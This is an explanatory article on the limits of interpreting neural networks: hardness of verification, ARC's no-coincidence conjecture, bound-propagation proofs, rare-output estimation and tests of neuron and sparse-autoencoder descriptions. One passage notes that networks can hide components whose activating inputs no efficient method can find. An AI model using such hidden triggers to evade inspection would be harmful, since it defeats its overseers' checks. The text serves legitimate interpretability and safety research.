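VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million parameters. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion, nearly 3,000 times as many. The vision transformers are a better guide to how verifiers handle attention, but they have fewer than 80,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard transformer component, with one that is easier to analyse.

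The difference in domain is even larger than the difference in size. For the vision transformers, each question covers only the images whose colour values are all within 1/255 of those in one given image. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so this region is less than 10^-6,400 of the volume of all possible images. Where the table includes questions about a trained network's whole domain, the network has at most six input variables. This fits the theory, in which running time can grow steeply with the number of inputs even for shallow networks.

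*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only runs a language model, without using its internals, may have to try every token sequence in the domain to establish a claim about all of them. If one sequence remains untested, another model could agree on every tested sequence and differ on that one. This argument doesn't rely on P ≠ NP, and it applies equally to trained and constructed models. A verifier can avoid the problem only by using the weights or prior knowledge about the model. The paper recommends restricting the domain to sets of sequences with a compact description, such as those that match a pattern.

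### Activation regions in trained networks

Trained networks also seem to have far fewer activation regions than the theoretical maximum, which is another reason for optimism. Hanin and Rolnick proved in 2019 that the average number of regions in a ReLU network with random initial weights is at most roughly the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. Depth doesn't appear in this bound. They also counted regions on two-dimensional slices of the input space and found that the counts stayed close to the bound during training, even when the network had to memorise random labels.

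For 300 neurons and five inputs, as in the aircraft networks, the bound is about 2.4 × 10^12 regions, which is still large but far below the 1.8 × 10^38 that the layer-by-layer count allows. With few inputs, typical networks may therefore be much easier to enumerate than the worst ones.

The bound is no help when there are many inputs. For 10,000 neurons and 3,072 inputs it is 10^12,288, which is larger than the number of conceivable activation patterns, about 10^3,010. Froese and colleagues note that researchers often assume real data lie close to a low-dimensional surface in the input space. If so, the relevant number of inputs may be smaller, and a network may have few regions near that surface, but a description of those regions is correct only there.

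The number of regions near the data can also be a poor guide to the number elsewhere. In 2024, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk reported that regions move away from the training examples and towards the boundaries between classes in classifiers trained for a long time. A count around the training examples would then fall while the network became more complicated elsewhere.

Training also leaves the network's behavior unconstrained on parts of the input space. Suppose a hidden neuron is off on every training input. Small changes to its weights usually don't affect the training error, so training leaves them as they are, apart from any weight decay. The neuron may still turn on for other inputs and activate a component in a later layer. Its weights are arbitrary, so there is no particular reason to expect them to encode a hard problem, but nothing in the training data makes them simple either.

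### What a proof of easiness would need

To turn the objection into a theorem, somebody would have to find a property of trained networks and prove that it makes the questions easy. The properties that theorists have tried so far don't suffice. Adolfi and colleagues showed, for example, that finding small sufficient circuits remains hard even when depth and weight size are limited. A useful property would probably have to reflect how training produced the weights, which these limits don't do.

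Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks contain components with activating inputs that no efficient method can find, even with full access to the weights. A theorem showing that activating inputs are easy to find would therefore have to exclude these networks, for instance by assuming that nobody designed the network to hide anything.

### Is there always a reason?

Suppose a component in a trained network is inactive on every input in a huge domain, even though, by a rough estimate, millions of inputs should activate it. Many people would expect there to be an explanation, which might be short enough to check. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center (a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment), turns this intuition into a mathematical conjecture.

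The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians are confident of some statements they can't prove. For example, most believe that every digit appears equally often in π. If 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, they would expect an explanation. Gowers's principle is that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

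The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are logic circuits in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. The circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It is called exceptional if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. If a component is active when the last n output bits are all zero, then the circuit is exceptional when that component is never active on the domain of inputs that end in n zeros.

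For n = 10, the domain has 2^20 inputs, or about a million. If the outputs behaved like random draws, each input would activate the component with probability 1/1,024, so we would expect about 1,024 active inputs. The probability of having no active inputs would be about e^(−1,024), or 10^(−445). Some circuits still have none because of their structure. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones.

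According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checker that reads a circuit and an advice string and has two properties:

- for every exceptional circuit, some advice string of polynomial length makes the checker accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string does.

The advice is meant to describe the structure that makes the circuit exceptional. The format of the advice matters because some facts are easy to explain in one format and not in another. For example, there is a short explanation of why the pigeonhole formula is unsatisfiable, but no short resolution proof.

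The centre chose this version after simpler ones failed. It first considered circuits with a single output bit that is always 1. A checker could handle those without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Many natural kinds of random circuit also give the same output on every input, so a constant output is not a coincidence. Reversible circuits avoid both problems. For n = 50, a random input from the domain would activate the component with a probability of about 10^-15, so a few samples provide almost no information.

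### Why the conjecture is compatible with NP-hardness

Deciding whether a reversible circuit is exceptional is coNP-hard. To see this, take any logic circuit C with n input bits and one output bit, and split the 3n bits of a new circuit into blocks x, y and z. The new circuit leaves x and y alone, and it flips every bit of z unless C(x) = 1. It is reversible, because running it twice restores the input. When z is all zeros, the output ends in zeros exactly if C(x) = 1. The new circuit is therefore exceptional exactly when no x satisfies C. (The centre's footnote has "satisfiable" here instead of "unsatisfiable", a slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

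If the checker had to reject every circuit that isn't exceptional, the conjecture would be equivalent to the unlikely claim that NP = coNP. The conjecture is much weaker because the checker may wrongly accept some circuits, including ones that encode logic puzzles, as long as it accepts at most 1% of random circuits. Typical surprises can therefore have short explanations even if the worst case is hard.

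So the checker's acceptance doesn't prove that the component is never active. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. On the domain, the scrambled part receives only 2^n different inputs, each with a probability of 2^-n of activating the component. The expected number of activating inputs is one, and the probability of none is about 1/e, or 37%. The checker must accept every such circuit on which the component is never active. If it can't distinguish these circuits from the rest, it will also accept many on which the component is sometimes active.

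The conjecture also says only that the advice exists. Finding it could still take exponential time.

### What would refute it

A single exceptional circuit wouldn't refute the conjecture, since a checker can have a built-in list of exceptions. A refutation would have to show that every polynomial-time checker either accepts too many random circuits or misses some exceptional ones. Eric Neyman, a researcher at the centre, notes that such an argument needn't identify the circuits the checker misses.

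The centre would probably also have to abandon the conjecture if exceptional circuits turned out to be common, says Jacob Hilton, another member of the centre, because the property would then no longer count as an outrageous coincidence. He thinks they are very unlikely to be common, because that would contradict a widely used assumption that sufficiently deep random reversible circuits are hard to tell apart from truly random ones.

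So far there is little direct evidence either way. Neyman reports that the exceptional circuits in some experiments with small reversible circuits had very obvious structure. But small circuits may be a poor guide, since they have little room for structure that is hard to see. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, with one extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily strong versions of itself. If any of those versions is false, then the weakened form or the extra assumption must also be false.

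The centre suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle the conjecture even if it is true, because they may not rule out a circuit that is exceptional by pure chance. The centre also concedes that the conjecture could be true for an uninteresting reason, such as a clever sampling method that nobody has thought of. In that case, the centre would want to revise the conjecture.

The centre is interested in trained networks, whose own surprising property is a much lower error on their training data than random networks have. It hopes to find structural explanations for this, though people may not be able to understand them. It says that if the conjecture proved false, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in this sense and change its research direction.

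Even if the conjecture is true, it would not settle the question for trained networks, because it is about random reversible circuits. It also covers only properties that would be extraordinarily unlikely by chance. If a rough estimate gives a neuron a one-in-three chance of being inactive on every input, its inactivity would not be surprising, and there may be no short explanation for it.

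## What can be proved or estimated without a complete answer?

Some fast methods can prove that a component is inactive on part of its domain, and others can estimate how rarely it is active. A guaranteed bound is always correct but may be too loose to be useful, while an estimate is often closer to the true value but may be wrong with nothing to indicate the error.

### Passing a box of inputs through a network

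A forward pass computes one number for each neuron on one input. Interval bounds give each neuron a range that contains its value on every input in a box. The highest weighted sum the incoming ranges allow uses the upper end of each range where the weight is positive and the lower end where it is negative. The lowest sum uses the opposite ends. Applying the ReLU to both sums gives the range of the neuron's output. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

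In the small network from earlier, h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and v has pre-activation h1 + h2 − 1/2. Over the whole unit square, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, which gives bounds of −1/2 and 3/2 on the pre-activation of v. The true maximum is 1/2. The upper bound is too high because it adds the largest values of h1 and h2, which no single input produces together. On the smaller box where x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 0.2, h1 and h2 are at most 0.2, so the pre-activation is at most −0.1. This proves that v is inactive on every input in that box.

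Linear bounds are tighter because they keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Over that range, the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The ReLU's output is at least 0 and at least z. Over the whole square, l is −1 and u is 1, so h1 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 is at most (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. When we add these bounds, x1 and x2 cancel, leaving 1, so the pre-activation of v is at most 1/2, which is its true maximum.

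| Box | Interval bounds on v | Linear bounds on v | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| x1 and x2 in [0, 0.5] | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | −0.5 to 0 |
| x1 and x2 in [0, 0.2] | −0.5 to −0.1 | −0.5 to −0.3 | −0.5 to −0.3 |
| x1 in [0.8, 1], x2 in [0, 0.2] | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

On the second box, only the linear bounds prove that v is inactive. On the last box, both methods prove that v is always active.

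Linear bounds cannot show that the neuron built earlier from a 3SAT formula is never active when the formula is unsatisfiable. The neuron's pre-activation is 1/2 minus a penalty for each unsatisfied clause and a penalty of 4p_i for each variable, where p_i = 1/2 − |x_i − 1/2|. Over the whole box, the linear upper bound on |x_i − 1/2| is 1/2 everywhere, so the lower bound on each p_i is zero. The clause penalties are zero at the centre of the box, where every input is 1/2, so the upper bound on the pre-activation is 1/2 for every formula. The true maximum for an unsatisfiable formula is at most −3/2. Interval bounds are even looser, giving an upper bound of 1/2 + 2n for n variables.

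Cutting the box at 1/2 along every variable makes the linear upper bound exact, because |x_i − 1/2| is linear on each piece, but it creates 2^n pieces. Fast bounds thus avoid the NP-hardness of deciding whether a component is ever active by being looser. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN combine linear bounds with splitting to decide cases that the bounds alone cannot. The certified circuits and some of the preimage bounds described earlier use the same technique.

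### Proofs that use the mechanism

Interval and linear bounds do not use any knowledge of what the network has learned. Knowing how a network works can make a proof about its entire domain much shorter, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed for small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no ReLU neurons. On average, the models answer correctly on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

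Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy, which amounts to a lower bound on the number of inputs for which the right answer scores higher than all the others. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the true accuracy. The second is the calculation itself for a particular model. Because the second part is by far the longer, they measure the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

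In these models, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The attention head copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so the largest number has the most influence on the output. The order of the numbers has little effect.

One proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. For the input 5, 17, 9, 12, it is roughly enough to check inputs made up of 17 (the largest number), 12 (the last number) and at most one of the other two. The proof therefore checks combinations of three numbers, however long the inputs are. Shorter proofs avoid checking these combinations by bounding parts of the network separately and assuming the worst case for each.

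| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 3.4 × 10^7 | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 2.1 × 10^6 | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging trick | 2.1 × 10^6 | 34.9% |

The drop in the last row has the same cause as the looseness of interval bounds. If two terms depend on the same number in the input, bounding them separately lets that number take a different value in each term. The averaging trick moves the part of one term that depends mainly on the shared number into the other term before bounding either. This doubles the proved accuracy while using about the same number of operations.

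Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. They also counted the free parameters that a complete description of the model's behaviour would still need, given the structure that a proof assumes. Running the model on every input leaves about a billion, one for each combination of an input and a possible answer. Checking combinations of three numbers leaves about 16,000, and bounding the parts separately leaves about 8,000.

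The tightness of a bound also depends on how accurately the explanation behind the proof describes the model. Some of the proofs treat a number's attention score as depending only on the number's size, which is nearly true of these models. These proofs gave tighter bounds for models that fit this description better, although with a lot of scatter.

All of these proofs cover every input, and they avoid the #P-hardness of exact counting by settling for bounds that may be loose. They also require someone to work out the mechanism first.

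### Neurons that add up to an integral

ReLU neurons are harder to summarise than a single attention head. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer with 512 ReLU neurons that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Earlier researchers had found what the ReLU layer computes by running it on all 3,481 input pairs. Yip and colleagues looked for an explanation that one could check from the weights alone.

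They found that almost every neuron responds mainly to one frequency k, and that its pre-activation is close to a cosine wave in a + b, shifted by some angle φ. Its effect on the score of each possible answer c is close to another cosine wave, shifted by 2φ. The angles of different neurons are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral over all angles:

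∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)).

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, as in a Riemann sum.

Yip and colleagues bound the error of this approximation by splitting the ReLU into a linear part, which is easy to handle exactly, and an absolute value. The slope of the absolute value part is never steeper than 2, which limits how far it can be from the top of each rectangle. A single pass over the neurons then gives an error bound that holds for every a, b and c. For the model's four main frequencies, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size. The actual error, computed by trying all inputs, was between 3% and 5%.

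A bound below 100% confirms that the integral describes a good part of what the neurons compute, but it doesn't prove that the network always adds correctly. The explanation fits some models better than others. Out of 151 models trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies for all neurons. These models had 358 main frequencies in total, and the measured errors were below 10% for 295 of them. For those 295 frequencies, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

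### Errors that nobody can prove cancel

In both studies, the bounds are loose because they assume that small errors combine in the worst possible way. In the modular addition network, the rectangles overlap too much in some places and too little in adjacent ones, and these errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues write that they don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

Gross and colleagues encountered a more severe version of this problem. The attention scores in their models come from multiplying four matrices. They tried replacing each matrix with a much simpler one that captures its main effect, which leaves a small error in each. The worst-case combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, so the proof no longer gave a useful accuracy bound. Multiplying out the full matrices shows that the combined error is small, but the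 simpler matrices were meant to avoid that computation.

If 1,000 errors of size 0.001 have random signs, their total is typically about 0.03, but the worst case is 1. With several layers, this gap between the typical and worst cases can multiply. The actual errors mostly cancel, which is unsurprising because random errors usually do, but that isn't enough for a proof. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise fails to build up across layers. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic arguments about what typically happens.

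### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Plain sampling is little help in estimating the probability of very rare events. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four methods for such events on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a chosen token gets the highest output score when the input tokens are drawn independently from a given distribution, such as random hexadecimal characters or common English words.

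Wu and Hilton measured the chosen tokens' probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, using about 4.3 billion random inputs per model and distribution. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would nearly always return zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the output only occurs when the input contains a token that normally has a probability of 1/1,000. If we draw inputs in which that token has a probability of 1/2, each occurrence of the output counts as only 1/500 of an occurrence. One method adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately, favouring tokens that tend to raise the target output's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find tokens that matter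 only in combination.

The other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs, record the activations or scores, and extrapolate, without searching for inputs that produce the target output. The better of them, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial activation vectors. Sorting the first parts lets QLD count the vectors that produce the target output without checking each one.

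Importance sampling was the most accurate method, followed by QLD. The fourth method, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

However, importance sampling depends on finding inputs that produce the output, and the estimate leaves out any that the search misses. It avoids the hardness of approximate counting because it doesn't reliably cover the domain. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the function as random immediately gives an estimated probability of 2^-256. This estimate doesn't settle whether any input in a particular domain gives that output.

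### How the choice of error measure changes the ranking

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports less favourable results for importance sampling on the same benchmark. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, partly because their error measure is undefined for an estimate of zero. Someone with a new model wouldn't know those true probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gives estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tends to overestimate their probabilities.

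Parulekar and Liu propose another method, which works on activation vectors instead of inputs. It starts with a population of vectors and repeatedly discards those furthest from producing the target token. It replaces them with copies of the survivors, then moves the copies at random. If half the population survives each round and it takes 30 rounds to reach the target, the estimated probability is 2^-30, or about one in a billion.

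When the error measure weighted overestimates and underestimates roughly equally, this method was more accurate than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When the measure penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The right choice therefore depends on whether missing a danger or raising a false alarm is worse.

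Methods that work on activations can also assign a positive probability to an event that no input causes. In the small network, a neuron with pre-activation h1 + h2 − 3/2 is never active on the unit square. But if we treat h1 and h2 as independent, each with its true distribution for random inputs, the estimated probability that the neuron is active is 1/384, or about 0.26%. QLD reduces this risk by choosing uncorrelated parts, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. The method of Parulekar and Liu moves its vectors according to a distribution fitted to real activations, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on the fit. Neither method guarantees a valid estimate in the worst case.

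### Estimating a network's average from its weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which proposed the no-coincidence conjecture, hopes to estimate a network's average output without random samples. In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* set out the matching sampling principle. The principle is that, for any type of network, some algorithm can estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling in about the same time, if it is given both the network and a suitable explanation of its structure. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and people needn't be able to understand it.

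The algorithm must be "mechanistic". ARC doesn't define this term formally, but it means roughly that the algorithm deduces its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, but the algorithm tries 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would estimate 100/2^n, because nothing it has deduced from the structure implies that the other inputs also give 1.

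ARC expects such an algorithm to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. For example, suppose an output is dangerous only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately with a few million samples and multiply the results. Sampling the dangerous output directly would take about 10^18 samples.

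ARC reports having solved the problem of estimating how often a group of random half-spaces overlap, which is equivalent to estimating how often a group of first-layer neurons with random weights and no biases are all active. A related method estimates the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. Neither result contradicts the #P-hardness of counting, because the weights or formulas are random and the estimates only have to be as accurate as sampling.

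### Random networks with several layers

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results so far. Its method, cumulant propagation, summarizes the distribution of activations by its cumulants and passes this summary through the network layer by layer. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the neurons' values, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how the distribution differs from a normal one.

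The small network shows how this works if x1 and x2 are independent standard normal values instead of coordinates of a point in the unit square. The difference x1 − x2 is then normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so h1 and h2 each average 0.564 by a standard formula. We can therefore calculate that the pre-activation of v averages 0.628 without running the network on any input. To estimate how often v is active, we also need the shape of the pre-activation's distribution. Approximating it as a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance gives 76.9%, but the true figure is 72.4%. Higher-order cumulants help correct such errors.

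Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with random weights and up to 256 neurons per layer, comparing it with sampling that used the same number of arithmetic operations. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower for four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants had a higher squared error than sampling.

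Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error, their method needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and the error is an average over random weights. In practice, the saving in time is smaller than the saving in operations, because some minor steps of the current implementation take up most of the running time.

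Another test was to estimate how often a neuron in the fourth hidden layer has a pre-activation above 3. Cumulant propagation used about as many operations as 5,695 forward passes. Sampling with that many passes is worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation's typical relative error was under 30% even for probabilities 100 times lower, or about two in a million.

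Wu and colleagues avoid the NP-hardness of guaranteeing a small relative error because their results concern typical random weights rather than every possible choice of weights. If someone chooses the weights to encode a puzzle, the high-order cumulants that the method leaves out may be important.

### From random to trained networks

A method that works for random networks may fail on trained ones, because training selects the weights. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked slightly worse than ordinary training with samples, possibly because the network stops being random as it learns. They expect that estimating trained networks will require information about the training process, to separate the structure produced by training from the remaining randomness.

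ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. The explanation for such a network would be a set of summary statistics collected during training. But even tiny networks are difficult when all their weights are trained. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC would regard a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling as a major research breakthrough for most of the larger models, including one with only 432 parameters.

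## Does useful interpretability need a complete characterisation?

Researchers can test most claims about components with just a forward pass or a well-chosen sample of inputs. But the claim that a component is never active on some kind of input requires ruling out activity on every such input, so the hardness results apply. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability needs claims of this kind, largely because they disagree about what safety requires.

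### What each claim requires

Suppose a researcher suspects that a component in a language model detects Arabic text. The table lists some claims the researcher might make.

| Claim | What establishes it |
|---|---|
| It is active on this text | One forward pass |
| It is active on most Arabic text | A sample of Arabic text from a stated source |
| Most text that activates it is Arabic | A sample of activating text from a stated source |
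| Changing its value changes the model's answers to these questions | Two forward passes per question, one with the change and one without |
| It is never active on text without Arabic | An answer for every such text |

As shown earlier, a few tens of thousands of samples are enough to estimate a rate to within one percentage point, however large the model is. But the rate depends on which collection of texts the samples come from. Suppose the component is active on 95% of Arabic texts and 1% of all others. Arabic texts then make up 49% of the activating texts in a collection that is 1% Arabic, and 99% in one that is half Arabic. The claim "It usually responds to Arabic" is therefore ambiguous unless the collection is specified.

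One French sentence that activates the component would refute the claim in the last row, but proving such a claim is coNP-hard even for a neuron above one hidden layer. The claim is at least precise, because a program can check whether a text contains Arabic letters. Nobody could prove a claim like "never active unless the user intends harm", even with unlimited computing time, without first defining harm.

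Researchers' standards of evidence mostly concern claims about what usually happens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that learn to rewrite a layer's values as a combination of a few active features chosen from many thousands. The review treats a feature's description as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. Support is moderate if the description predicts activity on new texts, and stronger, though still based on samples, if it also holds up on difficult negative examples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

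### How the data set changes a neuron's apparent meaning

A description can fit a very large sample and still fail on other text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ranked sentences by how strongly they activated a chosen neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences among 164,246 Quora questions asked what a song meant. The top sentences among 58,645 Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, and those among 198,085 sentences from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

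Neuron 221 is fairly typical. Two annotators read lists of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, compared with 14% of the lists of random sentences. But neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four data sets. Lists ranked along random directions in the layer's space showed patterns just as often as those for neurons, so a clear pattern doesn't even show that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

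Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to the data. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's data set from BERT's internal values, so each data set covers its own part of the space of those values. Sentences close together in that space also tend to be similar in meaning. The ten sentences that activate a neuron most in any one data set therefore often share a theme, whatever the neuron computes elsewhere in the space. Text from a different source corrected the first label, which more questions from Quora would not have done.

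The problem may be smaller for neurons that predict one particular next token, which are likely to behave more consistently. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), the examples that most strongly activated each of these neurons came from at least two parts of a mixed collection of text. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest values in only one kind of context.

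### Errors from too few samples

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of neurons.

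They read each description as a claim that the neuron is active on every string that fits the description and on no others. To test the first part of the claim, they had another model write 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. To test the second part, they searched a large body of text for strings that activate the neuron and checked whether those strings fit the description.

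On average, 64% of the strings that fitted a neuron's description activated the neuron, and 50% of the activating strings in the test set fitted the description. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence but active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Huang and colleagues built the test sets to expose errors, so the rates in ordinary text would be different. The descriptions do carry information, since randomly assigned descriptions predicted nothing.

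These errors did not show up in the original scores because each score used only ten texts, five that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The random texts reveal the mistake only if one of them contains "2001". If one text in 10,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five does is about one in 2,000. Testing the two years equally often would reveal the mistake almost immediately. Choosing samples where the description might fail can help far more than adding random ones.

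The number of components also matters, because a test that wrongly approves 5% of bad descriptions would approve about 800 out of 16,384. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* offers a method that limits the share of false approvals across a large set of features, even if the researcher decides during the test when to stop sampling. The method tests whether removing a feature changes the model's behaviour, not whether the feature's description is correct.

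### Errors from vague wording

Some descriptions can't be tested properly with any number of samples, because it isn't clear what they predict. Huang and colleagues quote the description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the words "related to". The description "pizza and related food items" is similarly vague, since it could mean toppings or all Italian food. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations. A short program would at least give a definite answer for every string.

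Other descriptions are easy to understand but too broad. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labelled "belt". To detect such cases, the method uses a language model to write new texts from the description, then compares how strongly these and random texts activate the feature. The clarity score is 1 if the new texts always activate it more strongly, 0 if they do so half the time, and 0.6 if they do so in 80% of comparisons.

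Puri and colleagues' experiments suggest that a shortage of examples is not the main problem. When the model that writes the descriptions received 50 activating texts instead of five, the average clarity for sparse autoencoder features rose only from 0.56 to 0.60. Descriptions from their own pipeline scored 0.57, compared with 0.43 for existing ones in the public database Neuronpedia. They say the main differences were the prompt and the preparation of the text. This comparison somewhat favours their pipeline, because they had used the same evaluation to improve the prompt.

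Negative examples that nearly fit a description are better at revealing that it is too broad. A sentence about a leather belt tests the label "belt" much better than a sentence about the weather. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) searches for sentences similar to the activating ones and finds that this exposes biases in existing methods. According to *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026), sparsity can make a feature labelled "reasoning" respond to a few stock phrases that usually accompany reasoning. A text with those phrases but no reasoning would test whether the feature is responding to the phrases or the reasoning.

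### Gaps in the components themselves

Sometimes the description is reasonable, but the component is inactive on some inputs that fit it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using descriptions. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature.

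Of 1,347 features that looked highly interpretable by a standard automated score, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The quality of the new texts doesn't explain this, because human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. Ten new texts per feature give only a rough estimate. A feature that responds to 70% of similar texts would still be active on five or fewer of the ten about 15% of the time, but much lower scores are harder to explain by chance.

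One known cause of gaps in what a feature responds to is that sparse autoencoders are trained to keep few features active. If a feature for algebra is active, the more general feature for mathematics may stay off. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) reports a similar case. One feature seemed to respond to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each feature looked sensible alone, and an expert noticed the gap only by comparing them.

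Kim and colleagues studied 16,384 features from one model. Three experts each assigned a final category to about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. The resulting labels put 45% to 51% of the features in the well-explained category. They attributed 84% to 89% of the failures to features with no coherent pattern, and most of the rest to descriptions that had missed a pattern. These figures are shaky because most of the labels came from the classifier, which scored only 0.23 to 0.29 against a reference set, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. A feature with several distinct meanings might also look incoherent in a list of 20 examples.

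High average scores can mislead as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that random baselines are competitive with a fully trained autoencoder on four common measures, so a good score doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the units the model uses.

### The argument from complexity

In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) argue that lack of access is not the main obstacle to understanding neural networks. They support this with hardness results for finding circuits, like those described earlier. Their argument challenges a common expectation in cognitive science. Because researchers can observe and alter every part of an artificial network, which they cannot do with a brain, many expect that taking such networks apart will be a shortcut to theories of the mind and to safer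 AI.

The hardness result is a good argument against expecting a fast method that works on every network, but a weaker one against hoping to understand a particular trained network or to find circuits that meet a looser standard.

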